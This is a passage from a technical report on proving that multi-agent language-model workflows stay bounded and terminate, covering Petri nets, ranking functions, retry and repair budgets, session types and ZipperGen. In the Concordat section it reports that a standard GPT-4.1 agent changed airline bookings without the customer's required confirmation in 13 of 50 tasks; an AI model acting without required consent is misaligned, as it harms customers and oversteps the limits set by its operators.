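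A workflow may also cancel all remaining work at once. A reset arc models this by emptying a place, however many marks it holds. Catherine Dufourd, Alain Finkel and Philippe Schnoebelen showed in 1998 that boundedness is undecidable for nets with reset arcs, although termination is decidable.

When a transition can empty the queue, a growing pair still proves that the run can continue forever, because extra marks never block a transition. But it no longer proves that the queue keeps growing, because the next reset removes the extra mark. Suppose three tasks are waiting and a `restart` transition empties the queue, then adds four. The queue grows from three tasks to four, but if `restart` fires again, it stays at four.

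| Feature of the net | Example in a workflow | Is boundedness decidable? | Is termination decidable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary places and transitions | Queues, approvals, budgets | Yes | Yes |
| Finitely many colours | Task types, priorities | Yes | Yes |
| Unlimited data that transitions compute with | Free text that affects routing | No | No |
| Tests for zero on two or more places | "When no tasks or drafts remain" | No | No |
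| Reset arcs | "Cancel everything in the queue" | No | Yes |

"No" means that no algorithm works for every such net, though many individual nets are still easy to check. One approach is to delete the zero tests and resets, then check whether the ordinary net that remains is bounded. If it is, the real net is bounded too, because deleting a zero test only allows more runs and deleting a reset only leaves more marks behind.

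This works for the pipeline with `splits`. The simplified net allows the orchestrator to assemble the report too early, which would invalidate a proof of soundness but doesn't affect the bound as long as it can happen only once. The method fails for the restart example because the simplified queue grows by four with each restart, so someone would have to prove the real cap of four by hand.

### How expensive is the check?

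Richard Lipton showed in 1976 that deciding boundedness can require memory exponential in the size of the net. Charles Rackoff showed two years later that exponential memory is enough, so the problem is EXPSPACE-complete. Karp and Miller's construction can need far more memory, because its tree can outgrow any tower of exponentials of fixed height.

Reachability, the question of whether a run can arrive at one exact marking, is harder still. It is Ackermann-complete, so the worst-case running time grows like the Ackermann function, faster than any fixed-height tower of exponentials. Jérôme Leroux and, independently, Wojciech Czerwiński and Łukasz Orlikowski proved the lower bound in 2021. Checking whether work piles up does not require solving reachability.

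Analyzing a Petri net remains hard even when each place holds at most one mark. Esparza's rule of thumb is that every interesting question about such nets is PSPACE-hard, meaning at least as hard as any problem that a program can solve with a polynomial amount of memory. One of the 14 examples is whether such a net has an infinite run. The proof builds a net that simulates a computer with limited memory, with one place for each symbol that each memory cell could hold.

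Few workflows look like that, and those in Xavier and colleagues' tests were tiny. *PetriBench* still verified the answers to its hardest boundedness problems, which average 144 places and 161 transitions, using an existing checker, TINA, alongside proofs and counterexamples. The number of nodes is therefore unlikely to be the obstacle for a typical workflow. Large numbers of distinguishable marks are a bigger danger. It makes sense to try the linear program first, since it explores no markings, and to use Karp and Miller's construction only if that fails.

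Four well-known checkers cover different parts of the job:

| Checker | Developed at | Nets it handles | What it offers for boundedness |
|---|---|---|---|
| TINA | LAAS-CNRS, Toulouse | Ordinary and timed | Karp–Miller graphs and place invariants |
| TAPAAL | Aalborg University | Ordinary, timed, and coloured with finite colours | A search up to a number of marks that the user sets |
| LoLA | University of Rostock | Ordinary | A search that skips redundant orderings, and the highest count in a place |
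| CPN Tools | Aarhus, later Eindhoven | Coloured, with rich data types | Simulation, and the range of counts if a full search finishes |

TINA fits this problem best because it can report that a net is unbounded instead of running out of memory. TINA and TAPAAL have also been developed more steadily than the other tools. LoLA has had few public releases, and the Eindhoven group has moved from CPN Tools to a successor, CPN IDE.

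### Petri nets built for agents

Several groups have proposed building agent software directly on Petri nets, which would remove the need to extract a net from Python code. How much have these groups verified?

*Beyond Prompt Chaining* (Borghoff, Bottoni and Pareschi, 2025) presents TB-CSPN, a design based on coloured Petri nets. A language model labels each incoming item with weighted topics, and fixed rules decide what happens next. The paper states that the transitions provide guarantees "including deadlock freedom and bounded execution", but it reports no proof or check of either. Its experiment measures speed. On 30 financial news items, TB-CSPN took 0.301 seconds per item and a LangGraph version took 0.802.

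The net probably doesn't explain that difference. The LangGraph version called a model three times per item, and TB-CSPN called it once. LangGraph doesn't require a model call at every step, so a developer could write the two later steps as ordinary code there too. The experiment shows that fewer model calls take less time. A boundedness proof would have been easy for the example, in which each item passes through three steps and never comes back, but it would have shown little about workflows with loops.

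Leu, of the University of Oradea, introduced Agentic-Nets in 2026, with six types of transition: routing, data transformation, web requests, single model calls, agents and commands. The types separate the deterministic part of a workflow from the part that depends on a model, which is useful for a proof. Leu says this supports reasoning about boundedness whichever model is used, and describes the evidence as a case study and a "preliminary analytical evaluation". Because an agent's whole loop is a single transition, a bound on the marks in the net doesn't limit the number of model calls inside the loop, so the loop needs a separate limit.

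*The Harness Control System* (2026) is a whitepaper for a runtime that is also named Agentic-Nets. It correctly lists boundedness among the questions with formal answers, but reports no boundedness check. Two of the runtime's features would make such a check difficult. Its marks are JSON documents, which can hold unlimited data. Its agents can also create new places and transitions during a run, so the running net may differ from the one that was checked.

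The runtime offers capacities, which are limits on how many marks a place may hold. If every place has an enforced capacity, the net is bounded by definition. But a capacity also blocks any step that would exceed it. Suppose the pipeline's queue has a capacity of three, with two tasks waiting and one draft under review. `replace` would add two tasks, but there is room for only one, so the orchestrator can't carry out the reviewer's verdict and the designer has to decide what happens next. Capacities also don't prevent the reviewer from rejecting a draft forever.

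Of these designs, Gu and Zhu's has the best evidence of boundedness. Their method for computing a supervisor, a controller that refuses unsafe actions, requires a bounded net. They use place invariants to verify boundedness for one example, their release agent's net.

### Can a language model do the check?

*PetriBench* tested whether language models can decide boundedness without tools. Half of the nets were bounded, so guessing would score 50%. The best score was 96.5% on the easy nets, from Gemini 3.8 Flash, and 69.0% on the hard ones, from GPT-5.6 Sol at its highest reasoning setting. Most models did no better than guessing on the hard nets. Most also did much better on unbounded nets than on bounded ones, which suggests a bias towards answering "unbounded". That bias is safer if the worry is runaway work, but it would reject many good workflows. Newer models will probably score higher,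 but a bare yes or no from a model is not a proof, and it makes little sense to rely on one when ordinary software can settle the question.

A language model can still help find the evidence. In *A Two-Stage Reflection and Reprompting Framework* (Hu and Mercangöz, 2026), a language model proposes a sequence of transitions that should lead to a target marking. A simulator replays the sequence step by step and, if a transition can't fire, returns the error so that the model can try again. The same approach would suit boundedness. A language model could suggest weights, or a sequence that makes the queue grow. A few lines of ordinary code could check the suggestion, so a wrong one would waste some time but could not lead to a false proof.

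## Proving that the workflow stops and computing its longest run

A bounded net can still run forever, for example when the reviewer keeps rejecting the same draft. To prove that every run ends, an analyst has to find something that each step uses up. If it is a number, its starting value also limits how long the run can last.

### A number that falls with every step

A ranking function gives each state of a program a value that falls with every step and cannot fall forever, so no run can be infinite. The 2025 survey *Termination Analysis of Linear-Constraint Programs* traces the method to Alan Turing in the late 1940s and credits Robert Floyd with popularising it in 1967.

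The simplest ranking function is a countdown. *Semantic Early-Stopping for Iterative LLM Agent Loops* (2026) describes a loop in which a critic reviews successive drafts. The loop can stop early if the drafts seem to have settled, but the termination proof relies only on a round counter that rises by one each round and forces an exit at a fixed maximum. The ranking function is therefore the number of rounds left. The paper drops the stronger claim that the drafts converge and treats convergence as something to measure.

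Every program that terminates has a ranking function, according to the survey, so searching for one without restrictions is as hard as deciding whether the program terminates. Practical methods search a limited class of functions. For Petri nets, the natural class is weighted sums of the number of marks in each place. The weights must be zero or more, and every transition must lower the sum by at least 1. Since no place can hold fewer than zero marks, the sum can't drop below zero, so a run has at most as many steps as the sum's starting value.

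Unlike in the test for boundedness, a place may have weight zero, so tokens can collect there without raising the sum. But every transition must lower the sum, whereas the boundedness test only requires that no transition raise it.

### Ten credits and 21 steps

To the pipeline with `replace`, we add a place named `credit` that starts with ten marks. The worker removes one mark from `credit` for each draft, and nothing ever adds one back. We give `request` and `draft` a weight of 1, `credit` a weight of 2, and `task` and `done` a weight of 0.

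| Transition | Removes | Adds | Change in the weighted sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| plan | 1 request | 3 tasks | −1 + 0 = −1 |
| work | 1 task, 1 credit | 1 draft | −2 + 1 = −1 |
| accept | 1 draft | 1 done | −1 + 0 = −1 |
| reject | 1 draft | 1 task | −1 + 0 = −1 |
| replace | 1 draft | 2 tasks | −1 + 0 = −1 |

The sum starts at 1 + 10 × 2 = 21, so no run has more than 21 steps. The bound is exact. If the planner runs once and the worker and reviewer then alternate ten times, with a rejection each time, the run has 21 steps. Each step is one model call, so this also caps the model calls at 21. (The net leaves out the final assembly of the report, which adds at most one step.)

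The run may well stop with work left in the queue. When the credits run out, three tasks remain if the reviewer rejected all ten drafts, and 13 remain if it replaced them all. No run can leave more than 13, because with weights of 3 for `request`, 2 for `draft` and 1 for everything else, the weighted sum starts at 13 and never rises.

Unlike a limit on each task's attempts, the credits work even when tasks multiply, because all tasks draw on the same ten.

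### When no weights exist

Suppose an analyst can't find suitable weights. Do they not exist, or has the analyst not looked hard enough?

No weights can work if some non-empty combination of transitions, with repeats allowed and order ignored, has a total effect that leaves every place at least as full as before. Each transition in the combination would have to lower the weighted sum, but together they don't lower any place. If no such combination exists, suitable weights do, by Farkas' lemma, a standard theorem about linear inequalities.

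In the pipeline without credits, one draft and one rejection form such a combination, because together they leave every place unchanged. The pipeline with credits has no such combination. It can't include drafting, because nothing replaces the credit that drafting uses up. Without drafting, it can't include a review, because nothing replaces the draft that the review uses up. That leaves only planning, which uses up a request that nothing replaces.

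Murata (1989), a survey of Petri nets, proves that any such combination can repeat forever if the net starts with enough marks. So the weights exist exactly when every run ends from *every* starting marking. Linear programming can determine in polynomial time whether the weights exist, and can also find those with the smallest starting sum. By linear programming duality, this sum equals the largest number of steps that the state equation permits when fractional steps are allowed. For the pipeline with ten credits, both numbers are 21.

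"Every starting marking" includes markings that no real run could reach, such as an orchestrator that is in two phases at once. A workflow can therefore fail the test and still always stop. Suppose an orchestrator moves items one at a time from pile A to pile B in one phase and moves them back in the other, and each return to the first phase uses one credit. The two kinds of move cancel out, so no weights exist. But the credits eventually run out, and with ten items and ten credits the orchestrator makes at most 220 moves.

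*Efficient Algorithms for Checking Fast Termination in VASS* (Brázdil, Kučera and colleagues, 2017) studies systems of this kind, which combine the counters of a Petri net with a control state such as the current phase. It proves that if suitable weights exist, the longest run grows in proportion to the starting counts. Otherwise, the longest run grows at least with their square, or never ends. Testing which case holds takes polynomial time, whereas deciding whether every run from a given start ends is EXPSPACE-complete. It is therefore easier to check whether a workflow stops quickly than whether it stops at all, and operators usually care more about whether it stops quickly.

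### Proofs that give no useful number

The two-phase workflow needs a different kind of ranking function, a list of numbers compared in lexicographic order, the way a dictionary orders words. The entries are, in order, the credits left, the phases left before the next credit, and the items left in the pile that the orchestrator is emptying. A later entry may rise whenever an earlier one falls. No such list of whole numbers can fall forever, so the run ends.

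A workflow may run for a very long time even when a lexicographic proof shows that it stops, as an example from Brázdil and colleagues illustrates. In terms of the two piles, suppose that each move turns one item into two. The same list still falls with every step, so the same proof still works. But each round trip now multiplies the number of items by four, so ten round trips turn one item into 1,048,576.

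In *Ranking Function Generation with LLMs for Termination* (2026), a language model proposes single ranking functions or lists of them, and a checker tests whether they prove termination. One plausible candidate in the paper is invalid because its values can drop below zero. Even a list that passes the check does not establish how many steps the run can take.

To bound the length of the longest run from a lexicographic proof, an analyst needs to know how far the later entries can rise each time an earlier one decreases. This is easy in most agent workflows, because a limit resets to a specified value.

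### Limits inside limits

The orchestrator forces the loop between `analyze` and `verify` to exit after five rounds. If `analyze` may take ten turns per round and the software that contacts the model tries each call up to three times, `analyze` can make up to 5 × 10 × 3 = 150 calls. `verify` makes one call per round, also with up to three tries, which adds up to 15 more. The limits multiply because the turn limit resets every round and the try limit resets every turn.

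A setting of three *retries* usually means four tries, which raises the 150 calls to 200. Tool calls also add to the count. In Liu's semantics, each round of a loop makes a model call and then a tool call, so a loop capped at 20 rounds can make 40 calls. But Liu's cost bound assumes at most one call per round and multiplies the number of rounds by the cost of the most expensive call. The bound is therefore too low whenever the model call and the tool call together cost more than the most expensive single call.

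The maximum number of model calls grows faster with delegation than with nesting. Suppose each agent can create up to three sub-agents, and delegation can go four levels below the top agent. That allows up to 1 + 3 + 9 + 27 + 81 = 121 agents. If each can take up to 25 turns, with one model call per turn, together they can make up to 3,025 calls.

The limit of three sub-agents has to cover an agent's whole lifetime. If an agent can create three per turn, it can create 75 in 25 turns, and four levels of delegation allow more than 32 million agents. Either limit could plausibly appear in a configuration file as `max_subagents: 3`.

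The depth also needs a limit unless the work shrinks at each level. *The Y-Combinator for LLMs* (2026) describes a system that splits a long text into k parts, splits those parts again, and stops when each part is short enough for the model to read. Its ranking function falls with every split, so the depth follows from the length of the text. If the text is 81 times the length the model can read and each split makes three parts, the system needs four levels of splits and 81 calls at the bottom. A task described in words has no comparable measure that must shrink. A sub-agent can pass on a task as hard as the one it received, or even the same task, so only a declared depth limit guarantees that delegation ends.

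A shared pool avoids most of this arithmetic. If all the agents draw on the same 500 calls and nothing refills the pool, they make at most 500 calls in total, however they delegate work. But one branch can use up the calls that the others need.

### A fixed plan with no way back

Wei's Graph Harness design, from April 2026, gives the simplest bound for a whole workflow. It uses a fixed, acyclic plan with retry limits and timeouts. Each step ends as executed, failed, cancelled or skipped. These states are absorbing, meaning a step never leaves one after entering it.

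Suppose a workflow runs four steps in a row, `gather`, `outline`, `write` and `edit`, with 2, 2, 4 and 1 retries. Each step can run once more than its number of retries, so the workflow allows at most 3 + 3 + 5 + 2 = 13 attempts. Wei bounds the running time instead. It multiplies each step's timeout by its number of attempts, sums the results, and adds a separate timeout for every wait for a human. With a ten-minute timeout per attempt and no human steps, the run lasts at most 130 minutes.

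The theorem is correct about attempts, though Wei's proof sketch miscounts state changes. It limits them to the number of steps times the number of non-final states, which is 4 × 6 = 24 here. But a retry sends a step back through states it has already visited, so the four steps change state 48 times in total if they use all their retries. The argument still works if it counts down the retries instead.

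The theorem also covers only one version of the plan. Graph Harness can request a new plan only after retries and local fixes have failed, but this order doesn't limit the number of new plans. Each new plan's steps have their own budgets, so a bound for the whole task also needs a cap on plan versions.

Nobody has implemented the design, so there is no evidence yet of how often real tasks fit a plan that never returns to a finished step.

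### Sending work back

Many tasks won't fit this kind of workflow because they may need to rerun a finished step. For example, `edit` may keep failing because `gather` missed an important source. More attempts at editing would then waste money, and the useful response is a repair, which runs `gather` again. Wei excludes repairs because the proof depends on finished steps staying finished.

Bhardwaj and colleagues' *Bounded Loops*, published in September 2026, lets a failing step send work back to an earlier step that the developer has declared in advance. When a step has used all its attempts and nothing else can run, the orchestrator returns to the declared step and reruns it and everything downstream. Each of those steps gets its full number of attempts again. A single number, R, limits how many of these repairs can happen in the whole run.

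If step v may take m_v attempts, the theorem gives

total attempts ≤ (R + 1) · Σ m_v.

With limits of 3, 3, 5 and 2 and R = 2, the total is at most 3 × 13 = 39. An operator can work this out from the configuration before the run starts.

The proof uses a lexicographic pair: the repairs left, then the attempts left. In the worst case, the pair for the four steps changes like this:

(2, 13) → … → (2, 0) → repair → (1, 13) → … → (1, 0) → repair → (0, 13) → … → (0, 0)

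Each attempt lowers the second number. A repair raises it again but lowers the first. One kind of event, the orchestrator selecting a step to run, changes neither number. Bhardwaj and colleagues prove separately that this happens at most once per step between repairs.

Because the attempts never refill beyond 13, the pair collapses into one number: 14 times the repairs left, plus the attempts left. An attempt lowers this number by 1, and a repair lowers it by 14 and raises it by at most 13. It starts at 41, which covers 39 attempts and two repairs. The doubling piles have no such fixed refill, which is why their proof gave no useful number. (In Petri-net terms, restoring a spent budget is a form of reset arc.)

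A run can reach 39 attempts if `edit` sends work back to `gather`, the first three steps pass only on their last attempts, and `edit` always fails. If `edit` can send work back only to `write`, each repair re-runs just two steps, which allow seven attempts in total. The maximum is then 13 + 2 × 7 = 27, so 39 is still a safe bound but a loose one. Bhardwaj and colleagues mention this kind of refinement but describe it as replacing the sum of all the limits with the sum over the steps that a repair re-runs. Taken literally, that gives 3 × 7 = 21, which is too low because the first pass still runs all four steps.

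The theorem assumes that every worker call and every check returns, and that no step is left waiting for a person's approval. It counts attempts, not model calls. If the worker behind `write` is an agent with 25 turns, one attempt can contain 25 calls.

### Do real runs match the predicted lengths?

A bound can be correct and still far too high to be useful. Bhardwaj and colleagues therefore tested their software on a loop that fills in missing checksums in a set of records. The worker fixed one record per attempt, and the limit was ten attempts. They tried nine workloads, ranging from one broken record to 16. In all nine, the loop made the predicted number of attempts, which was one per broken record, up to ten. With 12 and 16 broken records, the loop stopped after the tenth attempt without finishing.

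They also tested a rule that stops the loop after three attempts in a row without progress. The worker made progress for zero, one, two or four attempts and then stalled. The loop stopped after three, four, five and seven attempts respectively, again as predicted. With this rule, a stalled worker wasted three attempts instead of up to ten.

This is good evidence that the software counts correctly, but it is little evidence about agents. The worker was deterministic, and Bhardwaj and colleagues say they measured only the controller's arithmetic, not what an agent can do. Both tests also used a single loop without repairs, so they don't test the factor of R + 1.

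The no-progress rule is less predictable when progress is uneven. In their proof, Bhardwaj and colleagues count three attempts from the *last* useful one, but when describing the experiment they add three to the *number* of useful ones. The two methods agree in the experiment because all the useful attempts came first. But a worker that makes progress on attempts 1, 3 and 5 stops after attempt 8, whereas adding three to the number of useful attempts gives 6. A worker that changes something on every second attempt never triggers the rule, so a worst-case bound has to rely on the hard limit.

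### Does the repair limit have to be global?

Bhardwaj and colleagues require a single counter to limit repairs across the whole run. If each step had its own repair limit, they argue, two steps could keep repairing each other forever without either counter reaching its limit. Their software will not run a workflow that allows repairs without a global limit.

The argument that repairs can cycle holds only if a repair also resets the repair counter of the step that receives the work. Suppose P and Q may each request one repair. P uses its repair to send work back to Q, and the orchestrator resets Q, including its repair counter. Q then uses its repair to send work back to P, and the orchestrator resets P's counter. P can now request another repair, so the cycle can continue.

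The cycle stops if nothing restores the counters, because every repair lowers one counter and raises none. The total number of repairs is then at most the sum of the limits. Suppose `outline`, `write` and `edit` may each request one repair, and these limits replace R. The run then has at most three repairs, and therefore at most four passes and 4 × 13 = 52 attempts. The ranking function is the same pair as before, with the sum of the repair counters replacing the global counter.

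The example of P and Q also breaks the paper's rules. A repair may only go back to an earlier step in a graph without cycles, and P and Q can't each come before the other. Under those rules, the danger is worse, because a single step can cause it. When `edit` sends work back to `gather`, the orchestrator resets everything downstream of `gather`, which always includes `edit`. If that reset restores `edit`'s repair counter, `edit` can request the same repair forever.

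A repair limit can therefore belong to a single step, as long as nothing refills it during the run. A global counter is still better because there is only one number to declare and one place where a reset could go wrong. If the orchestrator keeps the repair count in memory, restarting after a crash sets it back to zero, and the run can exceed its bound. Bhardwaj and colleagues' software avoids this by reading the count from the run's permanent log. When they removed that safeguard to check whether their tests would detect the change, the test never finished.

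## Modelling the messages between agents with process calculi and session types

In the research pipeline, one orchestrator keeps the counters and decides whether a step may run again. Many multi-agent systems have no such orchestrator, and their agents send messages directly to each other, as the two agents behind the $47,000 bill apparently did. Whether a run ends then depends on how each agent responds to the others. A process calculus is a small formal language for describing programs that exchange messages in this way.

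### Named channels and private replies

A Petri net has a fixed set of places, and its marks are usually interchangeable. A process calculus describes processes that send and receive messages on named channels, and it needs only a few operators:

| Written | Meaning |
|---|---|
| `c!m` | Send message m on channel c |
| `c?x.P` | Wait for a message on c, call it x, then continue as P |
| `P ∥ Q` | Run P and Q at the same time |
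| `new c.P` | Create a channel c that no other process has yet, then continue as P |
| `repeat P` | Run as many copies of P as needed |

*Automatic Verification of Correspondences for Security Protocols* (2008) defines the last operator as an unbounded number of copies of a process running in parallel, so one line can describe a system that keeps creating new processes.

The pi-calculus, from about 1990, also lets a message carry the name of a channel. *An Ontological Analysis of Business Process Modeling and Execution* (2019) identifies this as its advance over an older calculus, CCS, because the links between components can change during the run. Agents that delegate work need exactly that. A client can create a private channel r and send it along with a question:

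`new r.( job!(question, r) ∥ r?answer.P )`

The server is `repeat job?(q, r).r!reply(q)`. It sends each reply on the channel that came with the question, so two clients can use it at once without getting each other's answers. It could also pass `q` and `r` to a specialist agent, which would answer the client directly.

An ordinary net would put all the replies in one place, where either client could take them. That is enough to show that replies don't pile up, but not that each client gets its own. The pi-calculus can make that distinction, but it can also simulate any computer, so no algorithm can decide for every process whether it stops.

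### Two agents that always answer

Suppose agent A listens on channel a and answers on b, and agent B does the reverse:

`A = a?x.( b!f(x) ∥ A )`

`B = b?y.( a!g(y) ∥ B )`

Here f and g stand for model calls. If the system starts with one message on a, it runs like this:

`a!m₀ ∥ A ∥ B → b!m₁ ∥ A ∥ B → a!m₂ ∥ A ∥ B → …`

After every step, exactly one message is waiting, and the agent that should receive it is ready. The system therefore never gets stuck, never accumulates work and never stops. This is true whatever the models write, because the agents answer every message, even "thanks, nothing further". If each agent answered with two messages, the system would still never stop, and the number of waiting messages would rise by one at every step.

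If an agent can stay silent when its model classifies the conversation as finished, a run can end, but it can also still go on forever. A counter guarantees that it ends. Each message carries the number of replies still allowed, each reply lowers that number by one, and no agent replies to a message numbered zero. A conversation that starts at 20 therefore has at most 20 replies. The software that delivers the messages has to write the number, because a model could reset it to 20.

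### Why queues are harder than counters

Real agents often have several messages waiting, and they usually read them in order of arrival. Daniel Brand and Pitro Zafiropulo proved in 1983 that two finite-state machines joined by an unbounded first-in, first-out channel in each direction can simulate any computer, which makes analysing such systems impossible in general.

The two machines can simulate a computer by keeping its memory in the queue as a string of letters, with a marker at the spot where the computer is working. The first machine reads letters from the front and sends them on, and the second sends each one back. When the marker comes round, the first machine changes the neighbouring letters as the computer's program requires. The machines complete one step of the computation each time the whole string goes round, and the first machine never has to store more than a few letters.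 An algorithm that could always decide whether such a pair gets stuck, or whether its queues stay below some fixed size, would solve the halting problem.

Petri nets avoid this because a place records the number of marks it holds but not their order. A net can therefore approximate the system, with one place for each agent state, one for each kind of message on each channel, and a receiver that can take any waiting message instead of only the oldest. Every run of the real system is also a run of this net, so if the net is bounded, the queues are too, and if the net always stops, so do the agents. If the net is unbounded or can run forever, the question stays open, because the order of messages might rule out the bad run in the real system.

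### Agreeing on the order of messages in advance

Brand and Zafiropulo's result concerns arbitrary machines, and session types avoid the problem by restricting which programs developers may write. Just as an ordinary type might restrict a value to whole numbers, a session type restricts the order of messages on a channel, for example to "send a draft, receive a verdict, end". A type checker rejects any program that departs from that order.

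With more than two participants, the developer writes a global type for the whole conversation, and a procedure named projection extracts each participant's part. Yoshida and van Glabbeek (2026), in *Formally Verified Liveness with Multiparty Session Types in Rocq*, formalise such a system in about 14,000 lines for the proof assistant Rocq. Take the pipeline's accept-or-reject loop, with an editor who receives the accepted draft:

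`G = Worker → Reviewer: draft. Reviewer → Worker: { accept: Reviewer → Editor: draft. end, reject: G }`

The worker's part is to send a draft, then finish on "accept" or start over on "reject". The editor's part is to wait for a draft. A participant that isn't involved in a choice must have the same part in every branch, as the editor does here. If we add a third verdict, `abandon`, which ends the protocol without telling the editor, the editor should wait in one branch and do nothing in another. The editor then has no projection, so the system rejects the protocol.

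Yoshida and van Glabbeek prove deadlock-freedom and liveness. Liveness means that any participant waiting to communicate eventually does. Neither property implies termination. If we remove the editor, the worker and reviewer can exchange drafts and rejections forever, and the protocol is still live because both keep communicating.

With the editor back in the protocol, the liveness theorem doesn't apply. It covers only balanced protocols, in which every remaining participant takes part within some fixed number of steps on every path, including any path that ends sooner. On the path where the reviewer always rejects, the editor never takes part. So the theorem excludes the case where a participant waits for a loop to finish and the loop may not end.

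### A participant that nobody can type-check

Checking session types requires each participant to be a program that the type checker can read, and a language model isn't one. *Concordat* (Sikaroudi, 2026) therefore enforces the protocol during the run. It is a Python library that tracks the state of the conversation and offers the model only the tools that the protocol allows in that state.

Sikaroudi tested it on 50 airline-booking tasks with simulated customers who at first refused to confirm a change. The standard agent, using GPT-4.1, changed bookings without the required "yes" in 13 tasks. The Concordat agent did so in none, with about the same task success. The 13 is more informative than the zero, which, as Sikaroudi points out, was guaranteed because the experiment and the library used the same test for a "yes".

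Concordat also checks that every state of a protocol can reach a final state, but the airline protocol can still loop forever. It can alternate between "chatting" and "confirmed", and the agent's instructions tell the model to keep asking for a "yes" as long as the customer wants the change. If neither side gives up, only a budget or a turn limit ends the conversation.

### ZipperGen

Bollig and colleagues take a different route with their system, ZipperGen, from April 2026. A developer writes one global workflow, and the system generates a separate program for each participant. The language has six constructs:

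| Construct | Meaning |
|---|---|
| `ε` | Do nothing |
| `msg A(x) → B(y)` | A sends x, and B stores it as y |
| `act A: y = f(x)` | A makes a model call or tool call, or gets human input |
| `P; Q` | Do P, then Q |
| `if c@B then P else Q` | B alone chooses the branch |
| `while c@B do P exit Q` | B alone chooses whether to repeat P or leave through Q |

The `@B` makes B the owner of the decision. Here is the review loop, after a first draft and review:

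```
while rejected@Reviewer do {
  msg Reviewer(notes) → Worker(notes)
  act Worker: draft = revise(notes)
  msg Worker(draft) → Reviewer(draft)
  act Reviewer: (rejected, notes) = review(draft)
} exit {
  msg Reviewer(draft) → Editor(draft)
}
```

Only the reviewer knows the value of `rejected`, so how do the worker and editor know when the loop is over? ZipperGen adds control messages. At each decision, the owner tells everyone who appears in the loop or its exit which way the run is going. The projected programs behave like this:

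| Participant | If the reviewer rejects | If the reviewer accepts |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewer | Signals "again" to both, sends notes, waits for a draft, reviews it | Signals "exit" to both, sends the draft to the editor |
| Worker | Receives "again", then the notes, revises, sends the draft | Receives "exit" and finishes |
| Editor | Receives "again" and waits for the next signal | Receives "exit", then the draft |

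These signals are sometimes unavoidable. In an example from Bollig and colleagues, A tosses a coin until it lands tails, and B must take one step per toss. They exchange no ordinary messages, so without a signal B can't determine how many steps to take.

The signals also prevent agents from processing messages in the wrong order. In another of their examples, a planner sends a plan to a human reviewer and an executor, and both report to a coordinator. If the executor is faster, a coordinator that takes whatever arrives first will process the result before the critique, and the run can't finish correctly. The planner therefore signals to the coordinator that a critique is coming, and the coordinator waits for it before processing the result.

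Unlike the session-type system, this projection never fails. It handles the `abandon` verdict because the editor receives a signal for that branch too. The total size of the generated programs grows at most in proportion to the size of the workflow times the number of participants.

Two results justify the method. Once the control messages are deleted, the complete executions of the generated programs are exactly those of the global workflow. The generated programs are also deadlock-free, which here means that any partial execution can be extended to a complete one. The proof treats the six constructs one at a time. The hard case is `P; Q`, because some participants may have started Q while others are still executing P. The "zipper lemma" shows that P can always be finished in a way that is compatible with the part of Q already executed. The proof assistant Lean has checked all of these results.

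### What the guarantee leaves open

That definition requires only that a complete execution is still possible. This remains true after each rejection in the review loop, so the loop can reject drafts forever without violating deadlock-freedom. Bollig and colleagues include only finite executions in their semantics and explicitly assume that every loop eventually exits.

The medical example stops because its two models assess a patient, compare verdicts and reconsider only until they agree or a round counter reaches `max_rounds`. With a limit of five rounds, they make at most 2 + 2 × 5 = 12 model calls. This bound depends on how the actions update the counter, but the projection theorem treats the loop's condition as opaque, so an analyst has to prove the bound separately.

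A model call may also never return, which blocks every agent waiting for its result. Bollig and colleagues leave this problem to future work. A developer could wrap each call so that it returns an error value after a timeout. The wrapped call then counts as an ordinary action under the theorem.

The channels have no size limit either, so control messages can pile up. In the coin example, A never waits for B, so A may toss a thousand heads before B takes its first step, leaving a thousand signals in the queue. If B sends an acknowledgement after each step and A waits for it, the queue never holds more than one signal.

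A cap on the size of each channel probably wouldn't cause deadlocks, because the earliest unfinished event in the global workflow's order can always happen. If it is a send, all the earlier messages on that channel have already been received, so there is room for one more. If it is a receive, its message is at the front of the queue. Bollig and colleagues don't prove that a cap is safe.

### Workflows that a model writes during the run

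ZipperGen also lets a model plan part of the workflow. The model receives a task and a list of available actions, and writes a workflow in the same language. ZipperGen then checks, projects and runs this workflow with the same guarantee against deadlock. Writing one workflow is much easier for a model than writing several communicating programs that have to match.

By default, the planner may write only a straight sequence of steps. Because the sequence is finite, it always ends if its calls return. This argument no longer works once the developer permits `while`.

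Bollig and colleagues had six models generate workflows for two arithmetic expressions, five times each, with up to eight attempts per workflow. Three of the models never produced an acceptable workflow. GPT-4.1 produced an acceptable one on the first attempt all ten times, but only six of its workflows gave the right answer. The other four handled a division by zero wrongly and returned −10 instead of 0. The models are old and the test was tiny, but it shows that a workflow can pass every structural check and still compute the wrong result.

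### Fair termination

Some type systems guarantee that a conversation ends, provided that a participant who can always choose to stop eventually does. *Fair Termination of Asynchronous Binary Sessions* (Padovani and Zavattaro, 2025) describes a server that splits a request into tasks for a worker. Before each message, the server chooses freely between sending another task and sending "stop". The worker returns one result per task, and the server reads the results only after it has sent "stop".

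If the server never chooses "stop", the client never gets a response. Padovani and Zavattaro therefore prove termination under a fairness assumption. In the usual formulation, an infinite run is unfair if it keeps passing through states from which it could have ended. A process terminates fairly if every fair run is finite or, equivalently, if the process can still finish from every state it reaches. This is the same as the first condition of soundness.

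The fairness assumption doesn't make every process terminate. A process that can only choose between two copies of itself never deadlocks, but it doesn't terminate fairly because it has no way to finish. In well-typed programs, every message is eventually read and every waiting process eventually receives a message. However, the fairness assumption doesn't limit how many results may accumulate before "stop".

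A language model need not be fair. People often justify fairness with probability: if the reviewer accepts each draft with a probability of at least one in ten, whatever happened before, then the run ends with probability 1. But acceptance may become less likely as the conversation gets longer. Suppose the probability is 1/4 at the first review, then 1/9, 1/16 and so on. The reviewer can accept at every single review, yet the probability that it never does is

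3/4 × 8/9 × 15/16 × … = 1/2.

Half of all runs never end. A reviewer that always gives the same answer to the same input can be even worse. If it rejects a draft once, and the orchestrator keeps resubmitting that draft unchanged and without any history, it will reject the draft every time.

Even when fairness holds, it also doesn't limit the number of reviews. If every review has the same one-in-ten chance of acceptance, the average run has ten reviews, but about one run in 200 has more than 50. Someone who has to authorise the spending is better off with a loop that exits when a counter reaches a set limit, which makes the fairness assumption unnecessary.

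### Levels that run out

In *Ensuring Termination by Typability* (2006), Yuxin Deng and Davide Sangiorgi found a way to prove termination without assuming fairness. In their simplest type system for the pi-calculus, every channel has a whole-number level. A repeated process that receives on a channel may send only on channels with lower levels.

This gives a ranking function, which lists the number of waiting messages at each level, from the highest level down. When a repeated process receives a message, it removes that message from its level and adds messages only at lower levels, so the list decreases lexicographically. A channel's level is part of its type, so the rule also covers channels that processes create or pass on during the run.

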